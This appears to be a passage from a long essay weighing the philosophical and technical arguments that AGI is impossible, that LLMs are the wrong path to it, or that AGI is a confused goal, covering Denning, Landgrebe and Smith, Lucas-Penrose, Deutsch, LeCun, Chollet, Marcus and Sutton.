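
Dreyfus's case implies that no hand-written program can have an ordinary person's grasp of language, and that no network can generalize as people do without a humanlike body. Nobody has built such a program, but LLMs already cast some doubt on the second claim. Though they still make mistakes that no person would, they handle a vast range of questions that nobody prepared them for.

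A follower of Dreyfus can answer that an LLM gets its sense of what matters from people with bodies, who wrote its training text and rated its answers. That is probably true, but explaining how a computer came to have such a sense doesn't show that computers can't have one.

### Denning and tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that is hard to state as rules. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand but usually can't say how.

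Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, makes tacit knowledge the centre of his case. He blames the field's troubles on two ideas that he traces to Turing's 1950 paper, that intelligence doesn't need a body and that an imitation game can detect it. His main argument has four steps:

1. A computer can work only with data and instructions that have a physical encoding.
2. Tacit knowledge can't be encoded.
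3. So a computer can't have tacit knowledge.
4. Human intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, so no computer will have human-level intelligence.

*True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, a summary by Denning's publisher, lists the five domains of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning does not capture: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture.

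Denning's evidence on common sense is Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. Lenat's team tried to give a computer the facts that everyone knows but nobody writes down, such as that dead people stay dead. After 40 years Cyc held 25 million entries, but Denning says even this wasn't enough to turn expert systems (programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement) into real experts. He concludes that much of what experts know can't be stated as propositions.

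Cyc is good evidence for that conclusion and for Dreyfus's regress, but it shows little about what a machine can learn, because people wrote most of its entries by hand. LLMs now answer many questions of the kind Lenat had in mind, though nobody entered the facts one by one.

Denning's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "encoded". If it means "put into words or rules", step 2 is true almost by definition, but step 1 is false because a computer can use knowledge that isn't in that form. If it means "stored in some physical form that a machine can use", step 1 is true, but step 2 doesn't follow from the fact that people can't explain their skills.

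Face recognition illustrates the difference. Engineers train a network on photographs labelled with names until it can name the people in new photographs. The weights then encode the skill, although nobody ever stated it and nobody can work it out by reading the weights. Phones use such networks to recognize their owners, so machines have learned a skill that Polanyi gave as an example of what people know but can't explain.

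Polanyi knew that people also pass on skills without stating them. He described apprentices who watch and imitate a master, picking up rules that the master himself doesn't know. Training a machine on examples is not the same as apprenticeship, but neither requires anyone to state the rules. So the fact that people can't state how they do something doesn't mean a machine can't learn to do it.

Denning partly accepts this. According to his publisher's summary, he expects neural networks to form a tacit knowledge of their own, which people won't understand. "Machines cannot read our tacit knowledge and we cannot read theirs," he writes. This is a reasonable worry about controlling such machines, but in raising it he gives up the general form of step 3. He can now claim only that machines won't have the *human* kind of tacit knowledge, and a machine might do a job as well as a person by using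 its own kind.

He also admits that how people hold tacit knowledge is largely a mystery, and that nobody knows what to measure in the body to reveal it. But no one can rule out encoding this knowledge without knowing what form it takes.

### What a body might add

Denning's best answer is that tacit knowledge is embodied. He gives the example of a virtuoso violinist who can't tell a pupil how to play beautifully. He says a robot might watch and imitate her, but without a biological body it couldn't grasp how she or her audience feels when she plays.

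That may well be right, but it is a claim about experience. Like Searle's objection, it has little bearing on AGI as most surveys define it. Whether the robot could play as well as she does is a separate question. Of Denning's five domains, only the domain of feelings and perceptions is clearly about experience. The other four are at least partly about what someone can do, so a machine's performance in them counts as evidence.

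Embodiment could matter for performance too. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, and learns which objects are worth noticing by wanting some and getting hurt by others. A system that has only read about heaviness may talk about it adequately but fail at tasks in a kitchen. Dreyfus devoted a chapter to the body, and complained that a tradition from Plato to Descartes had treated it as an obstacle to reason. But he wrote that the computer has no body "at this stage at least". If computers lack a body, engineers can try to give them one, with cameras, motors and touch sensors, a view the AAAI report shared.

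A critic may object that a robot's body isn't alive, and that nothing matters to a robot because it doesn't get hungry or die. This might be a good reason to doubt that a robot could care about anything. To make this an argument against AGI, the critic has to name a task that only a creature that cares can do, and explain why a system that has learned from people who care couldn't do it.

Denning's one prediction about performance is that LLMs won't produce thought indistinguishable from human thought, which he says is the objective of the Turing Test. The evidence so far is against him, at least for short conversations. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that when GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular sort of person, judges who chatted with it and with a human for five minutes picked it as the human 73% of the time. Denning could ask for longer conversations and more expert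 judges. He rejects the test, so he could also say the result proves nothing, but then his prediction can't support his case either.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs a technology company in Cologne, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think the obstacle is mathematical. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argues that AGI is impossible because it would have to emulate human dialogue. No program can do that, they say, because there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue for it to implement.

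In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) extend this to the whole mind. They divide the world into logic systems and complex systems. People can predict the behaviour of a logic system, such as a nuclear reactor in normal operation, with equations. A reactor that gets out of control becomes a complex system, and brains, weather and economies are always complex systems. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, goes through the seven features Landgrebe and Smith use to identify complex systems. One is chaos, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow into large differences later. Another is that the parts of the system, and even the kinds of part, keep changing, so a modeller can't fix the variables in advance.

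For machine learning, the most important feature of complex systems is that they are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if watching one case for long enough gives the same averages as watching many cases at once. Rolling a fair die is ergodic, but a conversation isn't, because the meaning of a remark depends on what the speakers said earlier and what each of them wants. A statistical model relies on new data resembling the data it learned from. Landgrebe and Smith think conversation has no stable distribution to sample, so nobody can collect adequate training data.

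Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that their claim that complex systems can't be modelled could mean either that nobody knows a mathematical method for doing so or that no such method can exist. Their evidence supports the first reading, but their conclusion depends on the second. They say they mean strict impossibility, like Turing's 1936 result about programs that run forever, but they give no proof of that kind. On whether someone might invent new mathematics, they rely largely on the opinions of eminent physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the latest statement of the argument, describes it as a claim "about the availability of models", which still doesn't establish the second reading.

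Even if the argument about models is right, AGI might still be possible. Simon compares brains with hurricanes. Nobody can predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit weeks from now, but a computer can simulate a hurricane that behaves like a real one. Similarly, perhaps nobody could build a program that makes every choice a particular person would make, but AGI only requires a system with abilities in the human range, which need not match any particular person.

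People also don't seem to rely on accurate models of the complex systems around them. In Simon's example, someone who doesn't know whether it will rain packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. If rough rules and guesses are enough for people, a computer could presumably use them too.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe, so no training set could cover them. The count is right, but by the same argument children could not learn to talk, since they too hear only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations. The number of conversations rules out Block's table of stored replies, but not a system that can generalize.

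They have answered some of these objections. They deny that their argument requires a perfect copy of the mind, and say that nobody can model, however roughly, even a parrot that solves a new problem while looking for food. They say that ChatGPT's output resembles human intelligence only to some extent, and that it can respond only within its training material, whereas general intelligence must deal with new situations.

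The reply about the parrot assumes that people must understand an ability before they can build it, but the engineers who made LLMs had no adequate theory of conversation. The reply about ChatGPT has become less persuasive because models have since solved open problems in mathematics, and their training data can't have contained solutions that nobody had found.

Their argument rules out an exact forecast of an individual mind, probably correctly. The 2019 version also ruled out programs that converse as people do, a claim that LLMs have made very hard to believe. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, accept that machines can partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather, but insist that no machine will ever have a will or consciousness. However, a machine can meet their own definition of AGI by coping with the world about as well as people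 do, and a partial emulation might be good enough for that.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician's mind

The most ambitious argument against the computational premise starts from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, all exact enough that a machine could check every step. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

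Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that statements about proofs become statements about whole numbers. For any formal system S that covers enough arithmetic, he could then construct a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in S". If S proves G, then S can verify that proof by arithmetic and so also prove that G *has* a proof. This contradicts G, so S is inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it can't prove G, which is what G states, and G is therefore true.

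In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* sets out his reasoning. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic works by fixed operations, so its outputs are exactly the theorems of some formal system. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine can't produce. A person can see that the sentence is true, so the person's mind isn't that machine. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence.

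The weak step is the claim that "a person can see that the sentence is true". Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can usually prove that too. To conclude that G is true, a person must also know that S is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A mathematician may have good reasons from outside a simple system to trust it. But Lucas needs such reasons for a system that supposedly describes his whole mind, and it is hard to see how he could reason from outside that. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that such a system might be so complicated that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence.

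Lucas replied that people contradict themselves only by mistake, and that they drop a contradiction when they notice it. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert everything, which people don't do. This shows that people aren't that kind of machine. But they could still have an inconsistency they never discover, or reason in a way that stops a contradiction from spreading.

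C. H. Whiteley, another philosopher, made the objection more vivid with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. It would be odd to conclude that they have a kind of mind he lacks.

The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His version goes roughly as follows:

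1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F.
3. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. Given the assumption, F′ captures her reasoning too, but F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so no such F exists.

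So Penrose does have to assume that human reasoning is consistent. He also assumes that it is sound, which is a stronger condition, since a consistent system can still prove something false. The mathematician must also *know* that she is sound, and David Chalmers argues that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. If he is right, the contradiction in step 4 gives no reason to reject F.

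The history of mathematics also gives reason to doubt the assumption. As the computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out, Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake until 1890. Penrose answered that such errors are correctable, and that his argument concerns only what mathematicians hold to be "unassailably" true. McDermott found this too vague. Penrose's answer also leaves the problem unsolved, because mathematicians would still have to know that their sense of what is unassailable never fails.

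Gödel himself drew a more careful conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain kind are absolutely unsolvable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Lucas's view that Gödel favoured the first option, but neither option follows from the theorem alone.

At most, then, the argument rules out a machine that can do everything mathematicians can and that they can also understand and know to be sound. It doesn't rule out a machine that proves new theorems and sometimes makes mistakes, as mathematicians do. Turing recognized this by 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that a machine expected to be infallible can't also be intelligent.

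Penrose accepted that if a brain is physical and does something no computer can do, then some physical process must be beyond computation, and the conjecture behind the simulation argument is false. Known quantum mechanics includes no such process, so he proposed that consciousness depends on undiscovered physics acting through microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. Stanley Klein, a vision scientist, objected that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to make much difference to how neurons fire. His objection doesn't prove Penrose wrong, but nobody has shown that any process in a neuron, or anywhere else in nature, is impossible for a computer to simulate.

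## The case that machines could think but the field is going about it wrongly

David Deutsch, the physicist who stated the conjecture behind the simulation argument, agrees with Turing that a computer could think, but believes AI researchers have no idea how to make one do it. In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, he wrote that AGI must be possible because computers are universal (the Oxford Martin School published an abridged version, 2012). Yet he thought the field had made no progress toward AGI in sixty years, and he knew of no other important field whose experts held so many fundamental misconceptions.

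Several AI researchers now accept the computational premise but reject the scaling premise. The best known are Yann LeCun, François Chollet, Gary Marcus and Rich Sutton. They have an easier task than Penrose or Landgrebe and Smith, because they only have to show that LLMs lack something, not that no machine could ever have it. The disadvantage is that engineers can try to add whatever is missing.

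### Deutsch on guesses and criticism

Deutsch's argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess at explanations and then look for faults in them, rather than reaching theories by induction, or generalizing from repeated observations. Deutsch thinks all learning works this way, even a child's learning to talk. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he gives the example of someone who watches another person cut a groove in wood to start a fire. To imitate him, she has to guess what the groove is for. Statistical updating can help her choose between guesses she already has, but it can't give her a new one.

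If that is right, training on more data doesn't address the problem. Nobody knows how a mind comes up with new explanations, and Deutsch thinks nobody can program an AGI until someone finds out. He suspects that the answer is a single idea, because people have this ability and apes don't, even though the genetic difference between them is small.

Deutsch says in Joseph Noel Walker's *Against Bayesianism* that the future is not even approximately like the past. His example in *Creative Blocks* is the calendar. He had seen thousands of dates, all with years beginning with 19, before the years began with 20, and the change didn't surprise him because he understood calendars.

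But only a very crude learner would fail on this example. One that looked at whole years could learn that they count upwards, and predict 2000 from 1998 and 1999. Deutsch could reply that the learner didn't get the idea of looking at whole years from the data. That is true, and machine learning theorists accept the general point that a learner with no built-in preferences among patterns can't generalize at all. But those preferences can come from evolution or from an engineer's choice of network, neither of which requires a theory of creativity.

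Deutsch himself accepts that evolution produced human creativity, which is a counterexample to the claim that theory must come first. He also considers evolving AGIs from apelike programs in a virtual world. He objects that this would cause vast suffering, not that it couldn't work.

In Sana's 2025 interview *David Deutsch*, the physicist said that LLMs let him write about twice as fast and that he expects them to improve, but that their direction is "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. He works on the foundations of physics and isn't building an alternative. The sign of progress he hopes for is a paper that explains what general intelligence is. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to imagine a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and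 could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch said this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

### Thomas on errors that training can't reach

In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) expresses a view much like Deutsch's in mathematical terms. Thomas defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, and an AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve such knowledge without limit. By these definitions, a highly competent AI system can have little intelligence if people created the knowledge it uses.

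His main charge against LLMs is that the set of ideas open to them, their hypothesis space, is fixed:

H = { p_θ : θ ∈ Θ }

Here θ is one setting of all the network's weights, p_θ is the resulting rule for predicting tokens, and Θ is the set of all possible settings. Training, including reinforcement learning, only moves a network from one member of H to another. Giving a model longer to think changes how it draws answers from its rule, but not the rule. Thomas calls an error unreachable if no member of H can express the idea that would correct it. More data won't help with such an error. Engineers can enlarge H, for instance by adding an external memory, but the model can't do so itself.

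This matters only if H is too small, and a fixed H need not be. A brain with a fixed number of neurons can also do only a fixed range of things. Deutsch's point about universality counts against Thomas, because a model that can write and run programs, with enough memory, can express any hypothesis that a computer can, though it might still have no good way of finding the right one. Thomas is more persuasive when he asks how a system could come up with new hypotheses and criticize them.

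He also relies on a 1983 argument by Popper and David Miller that evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond the evidence. If the theory is that all swans are white, and the evidence is that the first hundred are, Popper and Miller say the part that goes further is "if the first hundred are white, they all are". Seeing a hundred white swans can't make that conditional more probable, and normally makes it less probable. Their algebra is correct. But even if this is the right way to divide up a theory, the hundred swans can still raise the probability that the next one will be white, which is all that a system that learns to predict needs.

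His best theorem is a standard one about causes, from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Storms often follow when a barometer falls, but forcing the needle down doesn't bring one on. Records of needles and storms can't show this by themselves, because they would look the same if the needle did cause storms. So nobody can learn the effects of interventions from passive observation without some assumption about causes, and a bigger network doesn't help. But an LLM's training text also includes explanations of how barometers work and reports of many experiments. And an AI agent that changes a program and runs it to see what happens is making its own interventions.

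### LeCun on world models

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The company is building *world models*, programs that predict how a given action will change the state of some part of the world. LeCun still thinks LLMs are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, and he told students in Paris so in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026).

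According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun argues that small children learn more about the world by looking at it than the largest LLM learns from everything written on the internet. He has elsewhere calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, which comes to about 10^14 bytes, or about as much as the training text of a large LLM. But most of the visual data is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next, and children born blind also learn to reason and talk without it.

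A better argument is about uncertainty. In October 2026 LeCun said that LLMs do well at coding and mathematics because the sequences there are predictable, while most real-world information is much less so (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). An LLM handles uncertainty by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. But no program can list every possible next frame of a video, and a network that learns to predict the exact pixels tends to produce a blurred average of the possible futures.

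LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the next frame instead of the frame itself:

1. An encoder network turns the current image into a list of numbers, called its representation.
2. A predictor network takes this representation and an action, and predicts the representation of the next image.
3. Training compares the prediction with the encoder's output for the image that actually came next.

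The representation can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact flutter of leaves. If the encoder turned every image into the same numbers, though, the predictions would always be right but useless, so designers have to set up the training to prevent this.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot data. Robot arms using it completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, according to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). In October 2026 LeCun and colleagues proposed H-JEPA, a stack of such models in which the higher ones predict further ahead and set subgoals for the lower ones. The robot results show that the method works for simple handling in controlled laboratories, but they don't show that LLMs couldn't learn the same things.

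LeCun has also helped to prove a limit on his own approach, in *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), written with Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku. Suppose a boat heads north in an unknown current, and a model predicts that it will travel 10 metres north. It does, but it also drifts 3 metres east. The paper proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't work out by itself, however big it is, where the boat would have ended up if it had headed east in the same current. This is because its training data never include two headings tried in the same current at the same moment.

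Their way round this is to assume that the boat's propulsion and the current act as separate forces:

estimate = actual outcome + prediction for east − prediction for north

If the model predicts 10 metres east for the other heading, the estimate is 13 metres east. In four simulated systems, this correction raised the share of variation the models explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. People supplied the missing information through an assumption about physics, as Thomas would have expected.

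*From Tokens to States* (2026) replies to LeCun that an LLM is already a restricted world model, whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. It adds that LLMs build richer models of the world in their activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. In a well-known 2022 experiment, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of Othello moves. They could read the positions of the pieces from its activations, and when they altered those activations, its moves changed to suit the altered board.

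Such internal models can be bad, though. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in New York, and it learned to give nearly perfect directions. But the map implied by its answers contained impossible streets, and when the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, the network's accuracy fell to 67%.

### Chollet on learning efficiently

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because a developer can buy skill with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weighting factors, his formula comes to roughly this:

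intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalization ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

By Chollet's measure, a student who reaches a given standard in Latin after fifty lessons is more intelligent than one who needs five hundred, unless the first had a head start, such as already knowing Italian. Chollet defines the quantities in this measure by the lengths of shortest programs, so, as with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate an exact score.

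Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) as a practical substitute. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a rule such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow" turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only what he considers basic human knowledge, such as what an object is, how to count and some simple geometry. Each has its own rule, and he keeps some puzzles secret, so memorizing old solutions shouldn't help much. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions, so the player must also discover the goal.

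*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He complained that LLMs had drawn attention and money away from other research. But that December he accepted that OpenAI's o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models couldn't. This was a big concession, since o3 was an LLM trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. His own company, Ndea, works on program synthesis, which searches for a short program that fits a few examples, using a neural network to guide the search.

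### Marcus on rules with variables

Gary Marcus's objection is older than LLMs. In the 1990s he trained a small network to repeat binary numbers, but used only even ones, which end in 0. When he tested it on 1111, it answered 1110. Each output digit had its own weights, and those for the last digit had only been trained to produce 0. A person would learn a rule with a variable, "for any x, answer x", and apply it to any number. Marcus calls this symbol manipulation, and he argues that neural networks without it will always be unreliable outside their training data.

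Marcus was right about that kind of network. LLMs use a different design, the transformer, which can copy a token from one part of a text to another whatever the token is. That gives them something like a variable, though they don't apply rules as dependably as an ordinary program does. Marcus still recommends *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He is now better known for his writing than for building such systems, but others have built some good ones. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) uses a language model to suggest extra lines and points in a geometry problem, and a symbolic program to derive what follows.

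### Sutton on learning from experience

In September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he disagrees with the many people who read his *The Bitter Lesson* as an argument for LLMs. He argued that LLMs learn what a person would say instead of learning what will happen, as animals do. Because an LLM has no goal in the world, nothing that happens can show it that it chose badly. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs. If they do, LLMs would be another example of the bitter lesson, because they depend so heavily on human knowledge.

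Patel suggested that an LLM could be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton thought that researchers who start from human knowledge tend not to move beyond it. Results in Go support his view. DeepMind's AlphaGo first trained on human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself and beat AlphaGo by 100 games to 0. But a program that has to learn about medicine or law can't practice as easily as a Go program, which can play millions of games against itself.

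Sutton has a stronger case about learning after release. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed once people are using it, so it can keep notes but doesn't otherwise learn from its work. Simply continuing to train it doesn't solve this. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave a network thousands of image-sorting tasks in sequence. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, because it had gradually lost the ability to learn. They prevented this by continually resetting a few little-used units.

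Sutton proposes an alternative called OaK, an agent that sets itself subproblems, learns skills for solving them, and learns to predict what those skills will do. LeCun is also working on continual learning. He helped develop a world model that adjusts while planning if its predictions turn out wrong, as described in NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026).

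### Whether a system trained to predict can only interpolate

Most of these critics argue, in some form, that because LLMs learn by predicting human text, they can only fill in the gaps between things people have already written.

Strictly speaking, to interpolate means to estimate something between known examples, such as the noon temperature from readings at eleven and one. LLMs hardly ever do this. Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and LeCun himself argued in 2021 that when data have more than about a hundred dimensions, a new example almost never lies within the region the old ones enclose. So the critics must mean something looser, such as recombining familiar ideas.

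The inference doesn't work in the looser sense either. Training determines what counts as a good prediction but not how the network arrives at one, and sometimes the best way to predict an answer is to work it out. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add hours on an imaginary 113-hour clock. After training on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, it got nearly all the others right. They found that its weights implemented a general method, which treats each number as an angle and adds by rotating. Marcus could fairly point out that the network would still fail on a number that was not in its training data.

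LLMs have also produced ideas that weren't in their training text. In 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur mathematician, used ChatGPT to solve the 60-year-old Erdős Problem #1196. The main idea came from ChatGPT, and leading mathematicians checked the result, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026).

Thomas attributes such successes to what he calls borrowed intelligence. The human asks good questions, notices mistakes and keeps only the best answers, so the model seems cleverer than it is. This probably explains many impressive transcripts, but it is less convincing here because Price could only choose among ideas that ChatGPT had already produced.

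The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes a narrower claim by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. He accepts that LLMs can find patterns, derive consequences and choose the most likely of the known explanations, but he thinks they can't invent a fundamentally new kind of explanation, as Einstein did. A system that learns by reducing its errors needs errors to reduce, and Newton's physics made very few. The main one was a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and Zahavy thinks such a system would have explained it as astronomers did, by supposing there was a hidden planet.

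Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of this ability, in which a model must rediscover relativity from only the evidence that Einstein had. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, thinks that today's models would probably fail. That may well be right, but nearly all people would fail too, so failing doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

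### Reinforcement learning, search and tools

Defenders of the field can also reply that almost nobody relies on prediction alone any more. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) points out that current LLMs also use multi-step reasoning, reinforcement learning and external tools. In a typical case, a model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model can thereby learn methods that no person has written down.

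These additions have undermined an older argument of LeCun's. It assumes that each token has a probability *e* of taking an answer off course, and that the model can never recover. An answer of *n* tokens would then have a probability of (1 − *e*)^*n* of being right. If *e* is one in a thousand and *n* is 10,000, that is about 1 in 22,000. But reasoning models often write that much and still reach the right answer, because they have learned to go back and correct mistakes.

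The critics can reply, with good reason, that the field conceded their point by making these additions. In 2025 Marcus noted that models such as o3 did better when they could write and run ordinary code, and claimed that this vindicated neurosymbolic AI. Sutton could say the same about reinforcement learning, and Chollet about search.

Anyone who believed that predicting more text would be enough has lost the argument. But the scaling premise also covers reinforcement learning, and companies added its methods to LLMs within a few years, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. To show that the whole approach is wrong, a critic has to name something that engineers can't add to an LLM.

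Continual learning is a plausible candidate for an ability that current methods can't produce. Researchers have struggled with it for decades, but that doesn't make it impossible. Deutsch proposes the ability to choose one's own problems. When an AI system writes many solutions and discards the bad ones, the process looks a lot like Popper's conjecture and criticism, but people still choose the problem and decide what counts as solving it. Deutsch would have to explain why a system that can generate and criticize solutions couldn't learn to do the same with problems.

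### Where the critics contradict one another

The critics disagree most sharply about reward. Sutton thinks that learning to get reward is the basis of intelligence. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that letting external rewards and punishments dominate an AGI's decisions would be "poison" to it. LeCun's 2022 plan, as Wang summarizes it in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is for machines that have their own objectives instead of external rewards and learn largely by observation, but Thomas's central theorem is that observation alone isn't enough.

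They also disagree about what designers should build in. Marcus wants explicit symbols, and Chollet searches for symbolic programs, but LeCun wants machines to reason in a way that is compatible with learning by gradually adjusting weights. Sutton thinks AI researchers keep making the mistake of building in human ideas about thought.

These critics disagree even about what the field should aim for. Sutton told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, but Deutsch thinks even apes lack the ability that matters. Deutsch also expects testing during an AGI's development to be counterproductive, whereas Chollet made a test to guide research toward AGI.

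These critics could all be right that LLMs lack something, and their agreement is some evidence for it because their ideas are otherwise so different. But their shared doubt about LLMs is no reason to expect any particular one of their alternatives to work, because the alternatives conflict. If Sutton is right, neurosymbolic systems will be overtaken by general methods that use more computation, as early chess programs built on human knowledge were. If Deutsch is right, Sutton's agents will never think of anything new.

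## The case that AGI is a confused goal and that tests do not measure intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith think nobody can build AGI, and Sutton thinks researchers are trying to build it the wrong way. Both arguments assume that AGI is definite enough for us to tell whether someone had built it. Other critics doubt this, saying that the term has no agreed meaning and that the tests AI researchers use don't measure intelligence. They therefore mainly dispute the behavioural premise.

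IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that some people define AGI by performance on benchmarks, and others by a system's internal workings or its economic impact. A system could meet the first definition but not the other two, so two researchers who both expect AGI in ten years may expect quite different things.

### Whether AGI is a sensible goal

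Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for a leading machine learning conference, argue that the field should give up AGI as its guiding aim. They deliberately don't define the term, because they think people who want different things from AI will go on defining it differently. They describe six "traps" that stop researchers from choosing good goals, and say that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

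- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and suppose that they want the same thing.
- **Supercharging bad science.** Vague concepts produce claims that nobody can refute. In one of their examples, researchers took a model's ability to link objects to their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination".
- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Deciding which abilities count as intelligence is partly a judgement about which abilities are worth having, but researchers present it as purely technical. The paper puts Legg and Hutter's measure in this category.
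- **Goal lottery.** Money, luck or fashion picks the goal, as when researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks.
- **Generality debt.** Calling a system "general" lets its makers put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning.
- **Normalized exclusion.** The people whom AI will affect have little say in its goals, and neither do experts from other fields, such as the psychologists who have studied intelligence for generations.

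Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to choose many specific goals instead, and to let more people help choose them. If the field must have a single aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That aim is at least as vague as AGI, though they might reply that everyone can see it is a question of values.

The first trap appears in surveys of AI researchers, where small changes in the definition move the forecast date by decades. The claim that AGI talk *worsens* all six is harder to establish. The paper gives examples but doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't, and most of the traps existed before AGI became fashionable. A vague goal can also be useful. Cancer is hundreds of diseases, and nobody has an exact definition of curing it, but the hope of a cure has attracted funding for a lot of good biology.

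One reply is to define AGI better, as Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do in 2023 by proposing levels of AGI, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin's team accept that such work might avoid some of the traps, but they mainly argue that people now attach so many hopes and fears to the word that a careful definition won't stop them from using it for hype. They may well be right. That would be a reason to stop using the word, but it doesn't show that machines can't come to match people at most intellectual tasks.

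LeCun, himself an AI researcher, has reached a similar conclusion. According to *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was*, he and three colleagues proposed in February 2026 that researchers abandon the concept of AGI and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence".

### Who gains from the word

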